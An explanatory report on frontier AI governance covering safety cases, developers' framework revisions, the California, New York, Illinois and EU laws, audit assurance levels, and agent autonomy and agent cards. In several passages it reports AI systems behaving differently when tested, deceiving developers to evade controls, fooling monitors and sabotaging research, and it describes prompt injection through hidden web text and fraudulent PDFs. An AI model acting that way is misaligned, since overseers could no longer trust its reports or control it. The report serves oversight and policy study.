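A safety case can cover the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra because one of its claims is about the model's conduct. Reviewers can also challenge its assumptions. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the true figure may be much worse than 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer can ask for evidence on that point. However, a safety case has no fixed pass mark, so a lenient reviewer can accept a poor argument. Anthropic has moved its own policy in the same direction and acknowledges this difficulty. It now recommends "a strong argument" instead of a fixed list of controls, which it found too rigid for future models. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer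 third parties to judge the arguments.

OpenAI has since called for a similar burden of proof across the industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. The first criterion would be that people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but accepts that such scores don't show whether anyone can control the model. Common rules are also meant to keep cautious companies from losing business to less cautious ones. Anthropic also gave other developers' conduct as a reason for changing its policy in February.

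### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 that no longer contained this general commitment.

Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one careful company could let the least careful developers set the pace. The paused company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

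Two promises to delay remain. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

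Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak protections. Anthropic had that situation in mind, and it is also when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, headlined its coverage "The end of voluntary pauses". Another objection is that Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is and how good its competitors' protections are, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

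In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was weaker than many readers thought. The company could always revise its policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. In an April update, it also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But any company has that freedom without a policy, and outsiders can't hold Anthropic to an optional pause.

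Anthropic's remaining promises became more relevant in November, when it stated in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, as thezvi reported. Anthropic must send a Risk Report on a highly capable model to an outside reviewer if the public version omits information important for judging the risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those from other developers' models, its board and the oversight trust must both approve the report.

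### Undisclosed changes to frameworks

Anthropic announced its retreat from the pause commitment and explained it at length. To measure how often developers leave out other changes when they explain a revision, Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven. Developers had published some account of what changed for eight of the pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no such account.

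Zhu matched each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and looked for additions. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or what followed from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For example, a statement that safeguards had become "less prescriptive" might identify the kind of commitment that had changed but not the specific ones. The strict measure, unlike the lenient one, counts such cases as undisclosed.

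| Revision | Material changes | Undisclosed, strict | Undisclosed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft v1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
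| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

For about a third of the changes, the difference between the two totals, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the texts to find out what had changed. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Its threshold for AI research had previously given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new version referred only to "historical rates", with no number.

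Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In Anthropic's February rewrite, the figure was 56 out of 60. Anthropic's account never identified some of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. On the strict measure, developers left 70% of weakenings undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings went undisclosed more often in seven of the eight pairs, though there were only 54 strengthenings in total. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the staff who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe what is new.

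The 64% figure is less certain than it appears. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change had been disclosed was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about partial disclosure, which affects the strict measure more than the lenient one. The strict figure also fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments.

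A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, removes much of the need for such judgements. Zhu checked one redline in full, for Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found all five material changes marked. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision missed two of the five on the strict measure. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, so the reader still has to work through them. Anthropic has published redlines for its smaller revisions since 2025, but not for the February rewrite.

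## Laws that require disclosure and audits

Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. A developer that never wrote one, or ignored its own, risked criticism but usually no penalty. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have since turned much of this material into legal duties for the largest developers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

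### From voluntary documents to legal duties

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. He then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

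SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law therefore mostly requires what the more careful developers were already doing. A system card or model card that contains the required information counts, so they don't need a new document.

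SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. Developers still decide what to promise, because the law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and internal use, but sets no thresholds or safeguards itself. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both when it dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026. The law doesn't require a marked-up copy of the new version, so changes like those Zhu found missing from developers' own accounts can still be hard to spot.

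### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws require two main public documents:

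- **A safety framework.** Only large developers need one. They must review it at least once a year.
- **A transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

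*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A typical system card covers a wider range of risks. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms such as addiction to AI.

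Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the final version in March 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A new state office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced an AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General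 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

New York does not require audits, but a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act does not give the centre a right to access developers' models, so how thoroughly it can evaluate them may depend on the developers' cooperation.

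The duties in Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begin in stages, though news reports give the start of 2027 as the date the law takes effect. Large developers must file a statement with the state from January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about a model. Software could then compare summaries from different developers, as Red Hat proposed for system cards.

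### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies to a wider range of models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

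The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Its Transparency chapter includes a standard form that marks which facts go to the Commission's AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, while the public may get only summaries. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

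The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The American state laws provide for civil penalties but no comparable power to take a model off the market.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
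| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| For the public | Training data summary; in some cases, summaries of the framework and model report | Framework and transparency report | Same as California | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
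| For the authorities | Technical documentation; framework and model report for systemic risk | Summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus an ownership statement | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| For customers | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Public documents only | Public documents only | Public documents only |
| Framework review | At least yearly under the code | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
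| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The EU's 3% fine would be $300 million for the larger developer. A state penalty may still matter because it puts a violation on the public record, but the fine alone gives a large company little reason to delay a profitable release.

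### Which incidents developers must report

The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

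However, the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A rival government could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering the duty, unless the theft also met another part of the definition. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

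If an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only under the last category. That category applies only if the agents deceived the developer and thereby showed a higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, but the exemption wouldn't cover unexpected deception in a test of hacking ability. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such an attack met the definition.

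Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. The states must publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Until then, the public will have no official figures for how many incidents developers report.

### Federal pressure and the White House accord

An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states also let their regulators accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of some state duties. In Illinois, those federal rules must include an equivalent independent audit, so a federal law that only required disclosure would not qualify.

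According to DLA Piper (2026), a bipartisan pair of legislators has released a discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", which would require large developers to undergo audits by independent organisations licensed by the government. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary, and breaking it does not in itself expose a company to a fine. But if a large developer falsely claimed to be managing catastrophic risk as it had promised in the accord, the claim could breach the state laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements about such risk and lead to a fine.

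### What an audit adds

An auditor compares a developer's disclosure with evidence the public can't see. Suppose a developer states that it tested a model for cyberattack abilities before release and followed its framework. A reader of the system card can check whether the argument is coherent, but an auditor can also rerun some of the tests, read the records of the release decision, and confirm that customers are using the model the developer tested.

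Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. A developer may have strict controls on its public model but weak ones on a more capable model that its staff use. It may also protect its public interface well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the interface's filters.

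Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
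| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the systems' inner workings; training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant safety communications; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
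| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the first two levels can find mistakes but is less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. The two highest levels still needed research and large investments. AAL-4 would suit situations where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

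### The Illinois audit

From 2028, the Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor reports on material departures from those rules and on the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

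This audit checks compliance and need not include any new test of a model. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, an auditor can find that the company skipped a promised safeguard, but a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting risk management to showing that it works as intended. That is true of the company's procedures, but an auditor can confirm that the company carried them all out without establishing that the model is safe.

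The law doesn't name an assurance level. It entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An ambitious auditor could use this access to carry out much of an AAL-2 audit, such as examining decision records and comparing them with what staff say, while a cautious one might mostly read documents. The published report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell which kind of audit was done, unless redactions hide it.

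The auditor's independence is also only partly protected. Neither company may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another the next year. Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections, including waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that discourage developers from shopping for a lenient auditor and, at AAL-3, payment by someone other than the audited company.

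The penalty for skipping the audit may also be too low. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A company considering only this year's costs would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit instead of breaking the law, though later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

### Openness and security

Auditors need access to the material that thieves and competitors most want, such as model weights, training data or details of the developer's monitoring. Sharing this material creates another place from which it can leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting it with methods that other industries already use. In company mergers, for example, a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. The developer should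 not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train the next model to pass them.

Cryptographic tools might let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models outside production.

Illinois lets developers limit note-taking and copying and require auditors to review materials on site. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding months later. The state is entitled only to the redacted report, so the auditor may know things that the regulator doesn't. The public will also see only the redacted report, as with METR's review of Anthropic.

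### Models used inside the company

The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and they define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, without publishing a report during that time. For example, if OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved its release, these laws would not require a public report on the model.

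*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. A misaligned model in that position could sabotage safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Its definition of these models includes ones that customers can also use, because the same model may have much wider access inside the company.

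Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Developers would report, for example, how much of their internal computing these models use, how long the models work without human direction, and whether anyone has tested the models' ability to fool their monitors. Four disclosures have priority because they offer large benefits at little cost or risk to the company. The state laws already cover some of these disclosures.

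| Priority disclosure | What the state laws require |
|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond | Partly covered: the framework must address models that get around oversight |
| How internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models | Not specified, though a confidential risk summary might include it |
| Which safeguards apply to internal models | Partly covered: the framework must explain how the developer manages internal risk |
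| What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Not specified |

The public framework describes the company's general approach. The summaries may discuss particular models, but they remain confidential. The laws require a summary of "any assessment" without listing what an assessment must contain. A developer can propose a schedule other than every three months. New York's regulator must agree to it, but California only requires that the schedule be reasonable and that the developer give written notice.

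The EU code goes somewhat further. As Charnock and colleagues point out, its model reports must describe how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But a report tied to a released model can miss internal work unrelated to that release. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Developers would publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

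Developers might object that such reports could help attackers evade the monitors they describe, or that news of a company moving most of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Confidential reporting would address much of this, but developers would still have an incentive to make weak safeguards look better. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, because a written record could expose them later, but they also expect companies to hesitate to reveal poor practices that could damage their reputation. Giving outsiders access guards against this better than a longer reporting form does. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several vulnerabilities that a report based on the company's existing knowledge would have missed.

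### The invoice agent's legal position

None of these laws requires anyone to check the invoice agent's tool calls. The American laws regulate the developer's documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. A false payment by the agent would also fall far below their $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage.

The company that runs the agent has no duties under the three state laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a covered developer. Fine-tuning the model on a few thousand old invoices normally wouldn't either, because the company itself would use only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ calculations. The company may report a suspected critical safety incident to the state, as any member of the public can.

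The company's position under the EU AI Act depends on what it built and how it uses the agent:

- **High-risk rules.** The main duties of deployers, such as human oversight and keeping logs, apply to listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and judging a person's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list.
- **Contact with people.** If the company built the agent itself and lets it email suppliers directly, it may have to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system.
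- **Staff knowledge.** The Act as adopted in 2024 also asks deployers to take steps to ensure that staff who operate AI systems understand them well enough.
- **Information from the developer.** A company that builds its own agent on a general-purpose model is entitled to documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. One that buys a finished agent would normally rely on the seller's instructions.

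No AI law described here requires the company to check the agent's payments before they go out, but other law gives it a strong financial reason to do so. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company will generally still owe the real supplier, and its contract with the bank or the agent's seller may decide who bears the loss.

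## Documentation and identification of AI agents

A model card covers only one part of an agent, the model. The agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its memory, how it plans its work and the settings for when it consults a person.

The same model card can cover two agents that pose very different risks. For example, two companies might run invoice agents on the same model. One agent can only search and read files, while the other can also make payments, starts work whenever an email arrives and keeps notes on each supplier. If a fraudster's PDF deceives the read-only agent, an employee gets a wrong answer. The same PDF could make the paying agent send money. It could also make that agent copy a false account number into its notes, which it might use a month later to pay a genuine invoice.

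An *agent card*, the structured record of a single agent, can cover these differences. It should also record how much the agent does without its user's involvement.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has more autonomy but less agency than an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback.

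The *autonomy levels* take their names from the user's role. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan the work and make the decisions | Finds the order that matches an invoice when an employee asks |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take over | Handles routine invoices while an employee handles disputed ones |
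| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause and request changes | Drafts a payment schedule and asks which suppliers matter most |
| L4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approve, refuse or supply a password | Pays alone up to €5,000 and asks above that |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the log and switch the agent off | Pays every invoice |

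L3 and L4 are the easiest to confuse, because the agent contacts its user at both. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At L3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while at L4 it chooses a bulleted format itself and asks only for confirmation.

Autonomy is a design choice, since the model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels in this example. A developer can run a strong model at L1, or a weak one at L5 if the tasks are simple. A lower level also doesn't guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs one easily obtained approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as an L5 agent that does it alone.

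*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses some of the same words differently, in a scale that names the AI's role instead of the user's. Its level 2 "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas at Feng and colleagues' L3 the user is the consultant.

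Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate. For example, a company might have to renew it after giving its invoice agent a tool that edits the supplier register.

To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone. If it missed a target success rate, they would repeat the test with a person who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least help the agent needs to reach the target determines its level. One weakness is that this method measures competence as well as design. An agent that pays every invoice without asking, and gets many wrong, would fail the test when working alone. Testers might rate it below L5, although in practice nobody supervises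 it.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The largest set of detailed agent cards comes from outside researchers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents. The researchers published it in February 2026 and revised it in May.

The final list, drawn from 95 candidates, has 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which automate work inside businesses. All are general-purpose products that anyone could use with little set-up. Each agent had to reach at least L2, make three or more tool calls by itself and be able to change things on a computer. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or otherwise significant developer.

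Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. They used only public information up to 31 December 2025 and did not test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments.

For each agent, eight fields cover safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The table gives the main counts from the revised paper.

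| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 (56%) |
| – for enterprise agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| – for browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| – for chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on outside testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with their own system card | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with published capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
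| Agents with no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 of 30 |
| Agents with no documented way for the user to stop them | 4 of 30 |

Many press reports use numbers from before the revision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that browser agents had the highest share of missing safety information, at 64%. In the revised numbers, enterprise agents have the highest share, and the number of agents with known incidents or security concerns rises from five to eight.

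The count of four system cards, for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, may be too high. The safety evaluation fields in the Claude Code entry refer to a section on agents in Anthropic's card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card.

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A "None found" entry therefore doesn't show that a safeguard is missing. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and shown the results only to customers. The researchers also searched mainly in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in other languages. Buyers can ask the seller about fields marked "None found".

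Even the completed fields average only 14 words, which is enough to record that a company tested its agent but seldom enough to explain how.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type more closely. ChatGPT Agent could use websites from within OpenAI's chat product. Comet is a browser from Perplexity, which is known for its AI search engine. Breeze, from the customer management software company HubSpot, lets businesses set up their own agents. The table describes all three as of the end of 2025.

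| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during set-up, L5 when events trigger it |
| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | Proceeds alone once started | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Containment | Virtual computer with limited network access | Nothing documented beyond defences against prompt injection | Works mainly on the customer's own data and tools |
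| Safety documents | Its own system card | No published safety evaluation or outside test of the agent | Security certificates, and a penetration test without published results |

Comet combined high autonomy with exposure to text from strangers. In 2025, security researchers showed that it could treat hidden text on a web page as commands, and that a specially made link could extract data from connected services. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection, but no results for Comet.

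Breeze could reach the same level of autonomy as Comet, but it worked mostly inside one company's systems, which Staufer and colleagues call a natural sandbox. This limits harm to outsiders, but an agent can still damage the company's own customer records, so a business has to consider which data it connects to the agent.

ChatGPT Agent's range of levels was a problem because a user could ask a factual question and then tell it to buy something in the same chat window, without noticing that the second request would have consequences outside the conversation.

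### Who can fill in the card

OpenAI made both the model and the software around it for ChatGPT Agent, so it could test them together. With Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the agent builder, and a customer decides what the agent does. If the company with the invoice agent had used a similar builder, its agent card would need information from the model's developer, the builder's supplier, and the company itself.

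| Entry | Invoice agent | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, test results and known weaknesses | Model's developer |
| Tools | Search, read, email, pay and delete | Builder's maker, and the company that enables them |
| Memory | Notes on each supplier, kept for a year | Builder's maker and the company |
| Autonomy and approval | L4; a manager approves payments above €5,000 | The company |
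| Stopping | Who can stop the agent, and what happens to a payment in progress | Builder's maker and the company |
| Tests | Results with a dummy bank account, including the fraudulent PDF | The company |
| Last change | Date of the latest change to the model, tools or instructions | All three |

Each business could describe its own part accurately even if nobody had tested the whole system. If the fraudulent PDF succeeded, the developer could say that it had warned about prompt injection, the builder's maker that it had offered an approval step, and the company that it had relied on the default settings. The last row is also hard to keep up to date. Breeze selects its model automatically, and if an invoice agent's builder did the same, the company's test results could become outdated even if the company changed nothing.

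Responsibility for documenting an agent stays divided even when one firm supplies both the model and the tool for building the agent. In 2026 OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which business customers build in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents that turn ChatGPT from a chatbot*, customers choose each agent's tools and data and decide when it needs permission. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* is an agent that checks a company's suppliers for sanctions and financial trouble. OpenAI can document the building tool, but only the customer knows which supplier records that agent reads and who acts on its reports.

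### Agent cards and self-description files

"Agent card" also has a technical meaning in the *Agent2Agent protocol* (A2A), a standard through which agents from different makers find each other and exchange work. An A2A agent card is a file in which an operator lists the agent's name, address, skills and accepted login methods for other agents to read. Six of the 30 agents in the Index, all enterprise platforms, support A2A.

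*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes another such file, the "Signature Agent Card". It lists an agent's identity and purpose, how many requests websites should expect from it, and the keys it uses to sign those requests.

| | Public agent card | A2A agent card | Signed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people judge an agent | Help other agents use it | Link a request to a published key |
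| Written by | Developer, deployer or outside researcher | Agent's operator | Agent's software, for each request |
| Typical content | Autonomy, safeguards, test results | Address, skills, login methods | Signature, expiry time, address of the key |
| Main gap | May be incomplete or out of date | The operator describes its own agent | No information about safety or permission |

Suppose the paper supplier runs a billing agent, and the invoice agent reads the billing agent's A2A card to find out where to request a missing invoice. A fraudster could publish a card listing the same name and skills but a different address, so the invoice agent needs some proof of who controls the address before relying on the card.

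### How a signed web request works

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet addresses and by the User-Agent header, in which a program names itself. Any program can send a false name, and cloud customers often share or change addresses. At the end of 2025, six agents in the Index used names like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's.

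Companies disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Perplexity argues that its assistant acts for a user as a human assistant would, and so need not follow robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid. Site owners want to know which visitors are agents so that they can set terms for them. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 after objecting that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself.

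Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for willing agents to do so. Suppose the invoice agent visits a supplier's website to download an invoice:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and chooses which parts to sign. These must include the supplier's site name or the full web address, and the location of the key directory. The software adds a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
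3. The software computes a signature with the private key and sends it with the request. Three headers carry the signature, the list of what it covers and the location of the directory.
4. The supplier's website gets the public key from the directory or from a saved copy.
5. The website checks the signature against the request. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part, and the website can reject a signature that has expired.
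6. The website applies its own rules and admits the agent, limits it or blocks it.

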